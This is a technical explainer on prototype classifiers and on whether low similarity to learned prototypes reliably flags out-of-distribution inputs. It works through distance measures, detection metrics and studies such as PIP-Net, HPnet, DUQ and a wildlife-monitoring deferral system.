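# Low similarity to learned prototypes as a sign that a classifier's prediction is unreliable

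## How a prototype classifier works and what makes an input unfamiliar

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from a large set of labeled pictures called the training data. A prototype classifier stores one or more reference points for each class, called prototypes, and gives a new picture the class of the prototype it most resembles. It also measures how similar the picture is to that prototype. If the similarity is low, the picture does not look much like anything the classifier has stored, and the label may be unreliable.

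*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that has learned only to tell cats from dogs and is then given a picture of an airplane. The classifier can only answer "cat" or "dog", so its prediction will be wrong.

### From picture to label

The network first turns the picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding or feature vector. The set of all such vectors is the feature space. Real embeddings are long. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examines several networks, one of which uses 1,024 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the cat prototype is at (4, 1) and the dog prototype is at (1, 4). A photo of a cat lands at (4, 2) and the airplane at (8, 7).

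The classifier then compares the input's vector with each prototype by computing the squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors' entries. The cat photo has a squared distance of 1 from the cat prototype and 13 from the dog prototype. The airplane photo has a squared distance of 52 from the cat prototype and 58 from the dog prototype.

The closest prototype then supplies the label, so both pictures come out as "cat". Many classifiers also report a probability. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, compute it with the softmax function, which turns class scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

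$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-d(f(x), c_k))}{\sum_{j} \exp(-d(f(x), c_j))}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the embedding, $c_k$ the prototype of class $k$ and $d$ the distance. The cat photo and the airplane both get a probability above 0.99 for "cat", because softmax weighs the classes only against each other. The distances themselves are wildly different, 1 against 52. Maximum similarity, the similarity between an input and its closest prototype, preserves that difference. (The example simply assumes that the network puts the airplane far from both prototypes. Whether real networks do so is much of the dispute.)

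### What a prototype can be

The simplest prototype is a class average. Snell and colleagues embed the labeled examples of a class and take their mean, $c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{i \in S_k} f(x_i)$, where $f$ is the embedding function and $S_k$ is the set of examples of class $k$. They designed this for few-shot learning, where a new class may have only one or five examples. Averages also take little memory to store and little computation to update. *MAUPITI* (2026) describes such a classifier for a small infrared sensor, which may have a few tens of kilobytes of memory. Each new labeled sample shifts its class average slightly, and adding a class means computing and storing one more average.

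The average of a class can be a poor prototype, though. If long-haired and short-haired cats form two separate clumps in the feature space, their mean lies between the clumps and may resemble neither. In *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) allow several prototypes per class. Training adjusts the prototypes and the network together, so that each training picture moves closer to a prototype of its own class and away from the nearest prototype of another class. The idea goes back to learning vector quantization, which began as a way to reduce the storage and computing time needed to compare an input with every training example. In these methods, as *A review of learning vector quantization classifiers* (2015) explains, an input gets the label of its closest prototype, and training moves the prototypes until they give the training samples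 the right labels.

A prototype can also stand for part of an object. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network for telling bird species apart, ProtoPNet, that produces one embedding for each cell of a 7-by-7 grid laid over the picture. It has ten prototypes per species. During training, a projection step replaces each prototype with the nearest cell embedding from a training picture of the same species, so a person can look up the patch of the photograph behind it. For a new picture, the network computes a similarity between every cell and every prototype $p$,

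$$\log \frac{\lVert z - p \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p \rVert^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $z$ is the cell's embedding and $\epsilon$ a small constant that keeps the fraction finite. It keeps the highest value for each prototype. In one of their examples, a picture of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 on a prototype for that bird's head and 1.447 on one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. A weighted sum of all these scores gives each species its total, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

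ProtoPNet chooses a label by adding up evidence from its prototype matches, so several moderate matches can produce a fairly high total. A version that tells cats from dogs might have prototypes for ears, muzzles and tails. In *This looks like what?*, a survey of such models, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) note that PIP-Net, a descendant of ProtoPNet, can abstain when it finds no confident match.

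At the other extreme, the classifier keeps every training example. Psychologists argued for decades over whether people sort things by prototypes or by remembered examples. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, point out that, technically, the two accounts differ only in how many points represent a category, and the same is true of machine classifiers. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, store the embeddings of the whole training set and measure how far a new input is from its $k$-th nearest neighbor. They use $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes with 50,000 training images. Because they measure the distance to the 50th neighbor rather than the first, a single odd training picture cannot make a strange input look familiar.

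### Three measures of similarity

A radial basis function turns Euclidean distance into a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$K(x, c) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert f(x) - c \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The similarity equals 1 when the embedding is at the prototype and falls toward 0 with distance, at a rate set by the length scale $\sigma$. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) uses a version that first multiplies the embedding by a learned matrix for each class and divides the squared distance by the number of entries in the prototype. Each class has one prototype, a moving average of its transformed embeddings that is updated during training. The model predicts the class of the closest prototype and uses the similarity to that prototype to measure uncertainty.

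Cosine similarity ignores how long the vectors are and looks only at the angle between them:

$$\cos(x, c) = \frac{f(x) \cdot c}{\lVert f(x) \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For vectors of length 1, squared Euclidean distance equals $2 - 2\cos$, so the two measures rank neighbors identically. Sun and colleagues scale their embeddings to length 1, so their search is in effect a cosine search.

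The Mahalanobis distance brings in the shape of the data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced it as a detector for neural networks. In the squared form that they use, it is

$$d_M(x, \mu_c) = (f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i = c}(f(x_i) - \mu_c)(f(x_i) - \mu_c)^\top$$

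where $\mu_c$ is the mean of class $c$, $y_i$ the label of training example $i$, and $N$ the number of training examples. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how widely training embeddings scatter around their own class means in each direction, and which entries tend to rise and fall together. Its inverse then shrinks differences along directions in which cats and dogs vary a lot anyway, and magnifies differences along directions in which they hardly vary. With no correlations and a variance of 1 everywhere, the formula reduces to squared Euclidean distance.

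Applied to the invented embeddings, with $\sigma = 2$ and a variance of 4 in the first entry and 1 in the second, the measures give these values:

| Measure | Cat photo, cat prototype | Cat photo, dog prototype | Airplane, cat prototype | Airplane, dog prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean distance | 1 | 13 | 52 | 58 |
| Radial basis function | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.0015 | 0.0007 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
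| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | 1 | 6.25 | 40 | 21.25 |

The choice of measure affects how similar the airplane is to each prototype. By cosine similarity, it is fairly similar to the cat prototype, because it lies in roughly the same direction, only much further out. Two dimensions exaggerate this effect, since inputs can differ in many more directions when there are hundreds of dimensions. By Mahalanobis distance, the airplane is still far from every prototype, but the nearest is now the dog.

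No measure suits every purpose. Snell and colleagues found that Euclidean distance gave substantially better few-shot accuracy than cosine distance. They suspect this is because the average of a set of examples minimizes the total squared Euclidean distance to them, but not the total cosine distance. Sun and colleagues, who wanted to detect unfamiliar inputs and kept every example, found it essential to scale the vectors to unit length.

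A shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$ cannot represent differences in spread between classes. Zubek and Kuncheva retell an example from psychology in which watermelons vary more in size than basketballs, so a sphere halfway between the two typical sizes is more likely to be a watermelon. Neither the two average sizes nor a $\Sigma$ that pools the scatter of all classes can capture this, so each class would need its own matrix.

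### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

In-distribution inputs come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different one. For the pet classifier, new photos of cats and dogs from the same collection are in-distribution. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the training distribution has almost none. The definition applies to pictures together with their labels, so a picture of a car is OOD for a set of animal pictures because no picture in that set is labeled "car".

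Inputs can differ from the training data in meaning or in appearance. Semantic shift introduces a class that the model has no label for, such as the airplane. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but keeps the same classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. With $X$ for inputs and $Y$ for labels, semantic shift changes $P(Y)$ by adding classes, and covariate shift changes $P(X)$. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that the two are not quite independent, since inputs from a new class generally look different too.

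Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift at all. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution because the classifier should still label it "dog". *COOkeD* (2025) takes the same position. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats two kinds of alarm as useful, one for unknown concepts, such as a bicycle, and another for conditions such as night-time driving, where the categories are familiar but performance will probably drop. A prototype score alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because a low value could come from an airplane or from a badly blurred dog, and the classifier has a correct label only for the dog.

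OOD inputs also vary in how much they differ from the training data. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble it, as a wolf resembles a dog, while far-OOD inputs, such as the airplane, plainly do not. Papers define these terms differently. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of a widely used benchmark, counted a dataset as near-OOD if it differed from the training data only in its classes, and as far-OOD if it also had an obviously different style. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) also applies the terms to covariate shift, using "near" for slight changes in appearance.

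For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues label out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets as near or far by their content. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that, so they label its test sets by how well existing detectors performed on each one. This is practical, but it makes the common finding that detectors do better on far-OOD sets partly true by construction, because those sets were labeled "far" based on detectors doing better on them.

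Unfamiliarity is only one reason to doubt a predicted label. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs is given an image of an airplane. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data and remains even for a fully informed predictor. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give the example of an image of a 3 that looks like an 8. Researchers disagree about whether low similarity to prototypes measures epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty.

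### From a score to a detector

To detect unfamiliar inputs, a detector compares each input's similarity score with a threshold $\lambda$. It accepts inputs that score $\lambda$ or more as in-distribution and rejects the rest. A common rule is to set $\lambda$ so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, which requires no OOD examples. The response to a rejection depends on the application. Müller and Hein list calling in a human, switching to a safe state and declining to give a prediction (abstention).

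Suppose the pet classifier gives 20 ordinary cat and dog photos these maximum similarities: 0.97, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87, 0.85, 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.78, 0.75, 0.72, 0.68, 0.60 and 0.35. The photo that scores 0.35 shows a dog half hidden behind a sofa. Five OOD pictures score as follows.

| OOD picture | Maximum similarity | Pet photos with a higher score, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
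| Airplane | 0.00 | 20 |
| Truck | 0.10 | 20 |
| Teapot | 0.40 | 19 |
| Fox | 0.70 | 17 |
| Wolf | 0.86 | 10 |

AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. There are 20 × 5 = 100 possible pairs, and the pet photo has the higher similarity in 20 + 20 + 19 + 17 + 10 = 86 of them, so the AUROC is 0.86. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. (The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the detector's hits against its false alarms as the threshold moves; the area equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.)

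The AUROC is 59/60, or 0.98, on the airplane, truck and teapot, but 27/40, or 0.68, on the fox and wolf. A test set with more wolves would lower the same detector's average AUROC, which is why benchmarks report near-OOD and far-OOD results separately.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so Euclidean distance and a plain radial basis function with one fixed $\sigma$ always get the same AUROC, even though their values differ. AUROC also doesn't measure how well the detector performs at any particular threshold.

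FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Here, that means accepting 19 of the 20 pet photos, so the threshold is 0.60 and the detector rejects the half-hidden dog. It wrongly accepts the fox and the wolf, which are two of the five OOD pictures, so the FPR95 is 40%.

Sun and colleagues define FPR95 this way, but not everyone does. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the "positive" class. Read literally, that makes FPR95 the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. To catch at least 95% of five pictures, the detector has to catch them all, including the wolf, so it must reject everything that scores 0.86 or less. That also rejects ten of the 20 pet photos, so the same detector with the same scores now has an FPR95 of 50%.

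## The view that an input matching no prototype should get no answer

Some researchers argue that a prototype classifier should give no answer when a picture resembles nothing it has stored, because it then has no reason to prefer any label. The argument runs as follows:

1. The label rests on the input's resemblance to stored cases. (Empirical: this depends on how the classifier works.)
2. This input resembles none of the stored cases. (Empirical: this depends on the input and on how the network measures resemblance.)
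3. So the label has no support. (This follows from 1 and 2.)
4. A classifier should not give a label that has no support. (A judgment about the costs of errors and of abstaining.)
5. So the classifier should abstain. (This follows from 3 and 4.)

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, built a classifier that can abstain when an input matches no prototype, and they sum up its abstentions with the phrase "I haven't seen this before". *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) says that if an input lies outside the range that a class's training examples cover, that class "lacks local authority to accept it". The paper measures coverage by the distance from the input to the nearest training examples of the class. The class must also cover the input better than its closest competitor does, most of the training examples around the input must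 belong to it, and the input must be closer to its average than to any other class's. A severe failure on any one of these four conditions raises the risk of rejection, so in this version of the view a close match is necessary for a label but not sufficient.

Whether a label depends on resemblance to prototypes varies with the classifier's design. In *Improving Explainability of Softmax Classifiers Using a Prototype-Based Joint Embedding Method*, Sit, Keith and Bergen (2024) built a network that picks its label solely from an image's similarity to one example of each class. If someone instead adds class averages to an ordinary classifier as a safety check, its final layer still picks the label without using them. Low similarity to the averages still shows that the input has unusual features, but because the label never depended on the averages, anyone who argues for withholding it must give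 a further reason to distrust it.

It is harder to establish that an input resembles none of the stored cases. If the network maps the airplane close to the cats, a failure known as feature collapse, the airplane has a close match and the argument for giving no answer does not apply.

An unsupported label can also be correct. The half-hidden dog that scored 0.35 in the earlier example would have been labelled "dog". Deciding whether to abstain therefore requires weighing the harm of a wrong label against the harm of withholding a right one. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) sets out the classical theory of how to do this. Each rejection has a fixed loss, and the best policy is to reject an input when the expected loss from the best label is higher than that. If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.3, the classifier should abstain whenever its chance of being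 wrong is above 30%.

However, this theory assumes complete knowledge of how inputs and labels go together, so it covers aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty. Nobody knows the true chance of error on an input unlike anything in the training data. The prototype argument's rule for that situation is to check that the input matches a prototype before trusting any probability.

### Why similarity must be read before normalization

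Suppose a classifier has three classes with one prototype each, and measures similarity with the kernel $K = \exp(-d^2/2)$, the radial basis function with a length scale of 1. It gets its probabilities by applying softmax to $-d^2/2$. Three inputs arrive:

| Input | Squared distances | Similarities | Softmax probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear match | 0.2, 8, 12 | 0.90, 0.02, 0.002 | 98%, 2%, under 1% |
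| Tie | 2, 2, 20 | 0.37, 0.37, 0.00005 | 50%, 50%, under 1% |
| No match | 18, 22, 24 | 0.0001, 0.00002, 0.000006 | 84%, 11%, 4% |

The last input is far from every prototype, with a maximum similarity of about 0.0001, but softmax still gives the first class 84%. Under the classical rule with a rejection cost of 0.3, the classifier would abstain on the tied input but label the last one.

The reason is easy to see once the probability is written in terms of the similarities:

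$$p_k = \frac{\exp(-d_k^2/2)}{\sum_j \exp(-d_j^2/2)} = \frac{K_k}{\sum_j K_j}$$

Adding the same amount $a$ to every squared distance multiplies every similarity by $\exp(-a/2)$, a factor that cancels when softmax divides by the total similarity. Subtracting 18 from each squared distance in the last row gives 0, 4 and 6, the values for an input that lies exactly on the first prototype and has a maximum similarity of 1. Softmax gives both inputs the same probabilities, including 84% for the top class, even though their total similarities differ. A classifier meant to abstain when nothing matches therefore has to use the similarities before they are normalized.

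Sit and colleagues tested this on small datasets, using a score based on the distance to the nearest class average, taken before the softmax. For a network trained on pictures of clothing and tested with handwritten digits as the OOD inputs, the score reached an AUROC of 0.951, compared with 0.843 for a standard network's softmax confidence. With the datasets swapped, the gap was much smaller, 0.992 against 0.984. The distance score and the softmax confidence come from different networks, though, so some of the gain may come from the training rather than the score.

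Some evidence also counts against relying on raw distance alone. In *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compress each picture into an embedding, classify it by its distance to prototypes, and rebuild the picture from the embedding. They found that the highest softmax probability worked better as an OOD score than the distance to the nearest prototype. They assume this is because classes may have lopsided shapes in the feature space and OOD inputs land between them. A plot of their CIFAR-10 model supports the second part of this explanation, since pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, appear mainly between the class prototypes.

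For example, suppose that in the three-prototype classifier an ordinary member of a widely scattered class has squared distances of 3, 15 and 15. Its maximum similarity is 0.22, lower than the tied input's 0.37, so a detector that uses only similarity would rank the ordinary input as more likely to be OOD. Softmax gives the ordinary input 99% confidence and the tied input 50%, which is the right order if the tied input is OOD and lies between two classes. Raw similarity can therefore miss OOD inputs that lie between classes, although normalization misses those far from every prototype.

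Orglmeister and colleagues settled on combining a ratio of distances with reconstruction error. They reasoned that an in-distribution input should fall in the region the prototypes mark out and that the network should reconstruct it well. The method was nearly perfect on handwritten digits, with an AUROC of 0.999 on near-OOD inputs. On the far more varied CIFAR-100, near-OOD AUROC fell to 0.65, and the network classified only 49% of ordinary test images correctly.

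### PIP-Net, a classifier that can score every class near zero

ProtoPNet, the bird classifier described earlier, ends in a softmax, so some species always gets the highest probability, however poor the matches are. Nauta and colleagues designed PIP-Net in 2023 to add up the evidence for each class without converting the totals to probabilities.

The network first divides a picture into a grid of patches, 26 by 26 in one version, and produces 768 numbers for each patch. Each number stands for one prototype. A softmax across the 768 numbers makes them sum to one, and training pushes each patch toward a value near 1 for a single prototype and near 0 for the rest. To learn the prototypes, the network sees two altered versions of the same patch and has to assign both to the same one. This stage uses no class labels. (A second training term makes sure that every prototype turns up somewhere in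 each batch of pictures, since otherwise the network could assign every patch to one prototype and be done.)

For each prototype $d$, PIP-Net then takes the highest value anywhere in the picture as the presence score $p_d$, a number between 0 and 1 that shows how strongly the prototype appears. Further matches don't add to the score, so it doesn't show how many patches match the prototype.

The score for a class is the sum of the presence scores multiplied by the class's weights. The weights are never negative, so a prototype can add evidence for a class and cannot take any away. More than 99% of the weights are zero. Suppose a small version for cats and dogs has three prototypes, with these invented weights:

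| Prototype | Weight for cat | Weight for dog |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed ear | 4 | 0 |
| Whiskers | 3 | 0 |
| Drooping ear | 0 | 5 |

A cat photo with presence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 gets 6.0 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". A photo of a cat and a dog together, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, gets 6.0 and 4.5. An airplane with scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01 gets 0.10 and 0.05, and these near-zero totals are how the classifier abstains. A softmax would turn the airplane's totals into 51% and 49%, which looks the same as the result for a photo with strong and almost equal evidence for both animals.

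Training is the awkward part, because the standard way to train a classifier needs probabilities, and so needs a softmax. Softmax is sensitive to the size of the scores, and the usual fix is to normalize them first. Nauta and colleagues rejected the common methods. Batch normalization shifts the values, so a prototype that is absent no longer scores zero. Dividing by the length of the vector keeps zero at zero, but it can inflate a score that was close to zero, and it makes each presence score depend on all the others. They used this function instead:

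$$o = \log\left((p\,\omega_c)^2 + 1\right)$$

Here $p$ is the list of presence scores and $\omega_c$ the weights. If the class total $p\,\omega_c$ is 0, then $o = \log 1 = 0$, so a class with no evidence still scores 0. Squaring shrinks small totals, so the airplane's 0.10 becomes 0.01. The logarithm compresses large ones, so the cat's 6.0 becomes 3.6. Adding large weights therefore raises the output little, and the network learns to drop the irrelevant ones. After training, PIP-Net discards both this function and the softmax and reports the plain totals.

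The 768 values for each patch must still sum to one, so a patch of airplane wing has to be assigned to some prototype. Class totals can still be low because most prototypes drop out during training. A version trained on cat and dog breeds kept about 172 of its 768 prototypes, and the rest carry no weight for any class. The wing patch can be assigned to one of those unused prototypes or spread thinly over many, but the design does not guarantee this.

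To test this, Nauta and colleagues trained one classifier on each of three datasets, which covered 37 breeds of cats and dogs, 200 species of birds and 196 models of cars. They measured each classifier's FPR95 on the other two datasets, with a separate threshold for each class.

| Model trained on | Pet images accepted | Bird images accepted | Car images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | – | 12.9% | 0.9% |
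| Birds | 8.1% | – | 1.1% |
| Cars | 5.6% | 7.8% | – |

The pets model rejected nearly all the cars and let through about one bird in eight. These results are good, but the test was easy because pets, birds and cars are very different. The two animal datasets, which have the most in common, gave the highest error rates. None of the tests used a wolf, a fox or a cat breed missing from the training set. PIP-Net's pretrained networks may also have learned to separate birds from cars before the prototype training began. The results include no comparison with another detector, so they show that PIP-Net can abstain on very different images, but not that its prototypes do this better than a simpler score would.

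### Matching "weapon" but no known weapon

Abstaining completely can discard useful information. A classifier trained to recognize only rifles may have no prototype that closely matches a revolver, but still have enough evidence to label it a weapon. Hase, Chen and colleagues (2019) proposed a model for such cases in *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes*, four years before PIP-Net. They point out that a person who cannot tell a pistol from an assault rifle may still respond properly because they know the object is a gun.

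Their model, HPnet, extends ProtoPNet to a tree of classes. At the top of the tree it has prototypes for broad categories such as animals, vehicles and weapons. Under each category it has another set for telling the members apart, with eight prototypes per class. A wheel prototype may help to identify a vehicle, while the prototypes for ambulances serve only to distinguish ambulances from pickups and sports cars. The probability of a specific class is the product of the probabilities along its branch:

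$$P(\text{ambulance} \mid x) = P(\text{vehicle} \mid x) \times P(\text{ambulance} \mid \text{vehicle}, x)$$

A separate detector for each category then estimates whether the input belongs to one of the category's known members. If the picture looks like a vehicle but the detector rates it as unlike the known vehicles, the answer is "novel vehicle". The classifier thus gives the supported part of the label and withholds the rest.

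Hase and colleagues trained HPnet on 15 ImageNet classes and tested it on 15 others from the same broad categories. It put 62% of the new images in the right category, compared with about 17% for guessing. An ordinary network without prototypes also got 62%, so although the prototypes made HPnet's decisions easier to inspect, they didn't make them more accurate.

HPnet recognized one forklift as a vehicle largely by its wheel, and the detector correctly marked it as novel. But HPnet classified only 61% of all the forklifts as vehicles and 53% of the revolvers as weapons, and it classified one revolver as an everyday object with a probability of 0.992. A revolver misclassified in this way cannot be labeled a "novel weapon", because the weapon detector's result applies only to inputs that the model has already classified as weapons.

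Half the images used to test the detectors came from known classes and half from new ones, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Threshold on the highest predicted probability | 52% |
| Support vector machine on the class scores | 75% |
| Logistic regression on the class scores | 75% |

The simple threshold was close to useless. Both of the better detectors used the class scores from before the softmax, which fits the point about normalization. But they had also learned from labeled examples of other new classes. The vehicle detector, for example, trained on cabs, tractors and mountain bikes to detect forklifts as novel. A classifier that abstains because nothing matches is supposed to need no such examples, and Hase and colleagues did not test a plain threshold on prototype similarity. The 75% result shows that the class scores contain information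 about novelty, but low similarity by itself might have done better or worse.

Classes can also share prototypes without a tree. In an attribute prototype network, a prototype stands for a property, such as a striped wing, that many classes may have. *A Simple and Explainable Method for Uncertainty Estimation Using Attribute Prototype Networks* (Zelenka, Göhring and colleagues, 2023) uses the similarity scores from such a network to measure how uncertain a prediction is, and treats the distance to the nearest prototype as a sign that an input is out-of-distribution. It reports useful results on several datasets. The method is appealing partly because the network already computes the similarities and a person can look up which attributes failed to match. However, a new species that combines familiar attributes in a new way could still match every prototype.

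In *Uncertainty-Aware Explanations Through Probabilistic Self-Explainable Neural Networks*, Vadillo, Santana and colleagues (2024) replaced fixed prototypes with probability distributions. Their model can then estimate the uncertainty in its explanation (which prototypes the input resembles) as well as in the label.

### Abstention in prototype networks since 2025

Much recent work on prototype networks does not test whether they abstain when they should. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) compares ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and a third model on 22 measures, including how stable the prototypes are under noise, how distinct they are from one another and how many the model uses. None of these measures covers abstention or the rejection of unfamiliar images, even though the ability to abstain was one of PIP-Net's three design goals.

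Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, likewise judge their bird classifier by its accuracy and by how well its prototypes cover the parts of a bird, but one of their findings is relevant to abstention. In their example of an American goldfinch, five of ProtoPNet's prototypes for the species respond to the background. Low similarity would then depend partly on the scenery, since an unfamiliar bird on a similar branch could match all five prototypes and a goldfinch photographed somewhere new could match none of them. Lin and Wright reduce the problem by penalizing, during training, prototypes that respond to the background, although they found that allowing a little background gave the best accuracy.

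An input can also match no prototype because training failed. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) tests PIP-Net on chest X-rays with 14 possible labels. The model made meaningful predictions for only two of them, "no finding" and "support devices". For the other 12, including pneumonia, its outputs were degenerate and it scored zero on every measure. Because the model was supposed to learn pneumonia, its failure to find evidence of it is no indication of whether an X-ray is unfamiliar. An abstention can be interpreted as a sign of an unfamiliar input only if the model is known to recognize what it was trained on.

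The most direct recent test of abstention is *Resolve, Clear, or Defer* (Potlapally, Brunda Yogananda and colleagues, 2026), a study in wildlife monitoring. It starts with thousands of image regions in which an automatic detector has found a possible animal. An expert labels 50 regions at a time, up to 800 in all, and each labeled region becomes a prototype. The system uses these prototypes to name the animal in each remaining region, dismiss the region as background, or leave it for an expert.

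To name an animal when using five neighbors, the system requires at least four of the region's five closest prototypes to belong to the same species. The region must also reach a minimum similarity to at least one of that species' prototypes. To set this minimum, the system measures how similar each prototype is to its closest match within the species and takes the lowest value. If those values are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 for three zebra prototypes, a new region must reach 0.7 with at least one of the three. The system cannot compute a minimum for a species with fewer than two prototypes, so it never assigns that species. It uses a separate vote, with embeddings from a different network, to dismiss a region as background.

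Potlapally and colleagues then forced the system to decide every case it had left for an expert and compared the results on two sets of camera-trap images.

| | ENA24, deferring | ENA24, forced | LoTE-Animal, deferring | LoTE-Animal, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic decisions that were wrong | 7.2% | 14.4% | 10.5% | 18.5% |
| Animals wrongly dismissed as background | 2.3% | 7.3% | 4.2% | 9.2% |
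| Animals correctly named without an expert | 74.1% | 79.3% | 74.4% | 81.6% |
| Regions an expert had to review | 20.3% | 7.2% | 19.6% | 2.0% |

The overall error rates understate how often the forced decisions were wrong, because they average them with the well-supported ones. On ENA24, the system had deferred about 13% of the regions. Forcing decisions on these added errors equal to nearly 8% of all regions, so roughly 59% of the forced decisions were wrong. The same calculation for LoTE-Animal gives about 55%. When the system had enough support to decide without being forced, it was wrong about 7% of the time on ENA24 and 11% on LoTE-Animal.

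This is good evidence that answers without enough prototype support are much less reliable. But more than 40% of the withheld decisions would have been right, and the deferrals left experts with about 1,400 extra regions to review on ENA24 and about 7,000 on LoTE-Animal. Whether the extra review is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong record would harm the survey.

The test does not isolate low similarity, however, because the system also defers when the votes are split. It deferred on a Przewalski's horse that got two of five votes from its own species and the rest from deer and onagers. That horse had nearby prototypes that disagreed, so it resembled the tie in the three-prototype example more than the input that matched nothing. Potlapally and colleagues do not report how many regions were deferred for low similarity alone.

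## The view that distance is informative only if the network preserves it

The argument for abstaining holds only if the network gives unfamiliar inputs unfamiliar embeddings. In the two-number example, the network put the airplane far from both prototypes. If it had put the airplane at (4, 2), where the cat photo landed, both pictures would have had a similarity of 0.88 to the cat prototype, and no threshold could have separated them. Van Amersfoort and colleagues named this failure feature collapse. They and several later groups accept low similarity as a warning only if the network does not map unfamiliar inputs onto familiar features.

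### Why ordinary training rewards collapse

A network learns by lowering a loss, a number that measures its mistakes on the training data. In a prototype classifier, the loss falls as each training picture moves closer to the prototype of its own class and further from the other prototypes. Cat photos differ in coat, pose and background, and the network can bring them together by discarding those differences, which often helps accuracy. But an unfamiliar picture may differ from the cats mainly in ways the network has learned to discard, and the network then places it close to them. The loss does not penalize this, because the training data contain no unfamiliar pictures.

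Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy case. Each input has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of $x_1$, apart from occasional random flips, so the best possible classifier ignores $x_2$.

Suppose a network keeps only $x_1$ as its embedding. The prototype for the positive class is then the average positive value of $x_1$, which is about 0.8 if the flips are rare. The second feature of the input (1, 1000) is 1,000 standard deviations from the mean, so the input is unlike anything in the training data. But its embedding is 1, only 0.2 from the prototype. The ordinary input (2, 0) has an embedding of 2, which is 1.2 from the prototype. Distance to the prototype therefore makes the ordinary input seem less familiar than the extreme one.

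Whether a detector should flag (1, 1000) depends on what $x_2$ is. If the features are medical measurements, a wildly abnormal $x_2$ is worth flagging, since the rule that links $x_1$ to the label may not hold for such an unusual patient. If $x_2$ is the surface temperature of a distant planet, the network should ignore it. The training data look the same in both cases, because $x_2$ is unrelated to the label in both. Someone therefore has to specify whether $x_2$ matters, since no training method can determine this from these data alone.

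So a network should not preserve every difference between inputs. If it did, the detector would flag inputs because of irrelevant changes, and classification would be harder because the network would have to represent those changes. Where people know that a change is irrelevant, van Amersfoort and colleagues suggest building that knowledge into the network. They use convolutional networks, which respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears in the picture, so moving a cat a few pixels to the left makes little difference.

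### How DUQ works

Their own method is deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ). It revives the radial basis function network, a design from the 1990s that researchers had abandoned because it was hard to train. With $e_c$ for the prototype of class $c$, its version of the kernel is

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\frac{1}{n}\lVert W_c f(x) - e_c \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $W_c$ is the learned matrix for class $c$ and $n$ the number of entries in the prototype (512 for CIFAR-10). Because each class has its own matrix, the cat class can ignore coat color without forcing the shared embedding to discard it. The length scale $\sigma$ is 0.1 in the experiments on pictures. At that setting, an average squared difference of 0.02 per entry lowers the similarity to 0.37, and one of 0.1 lowers it to 0.007.

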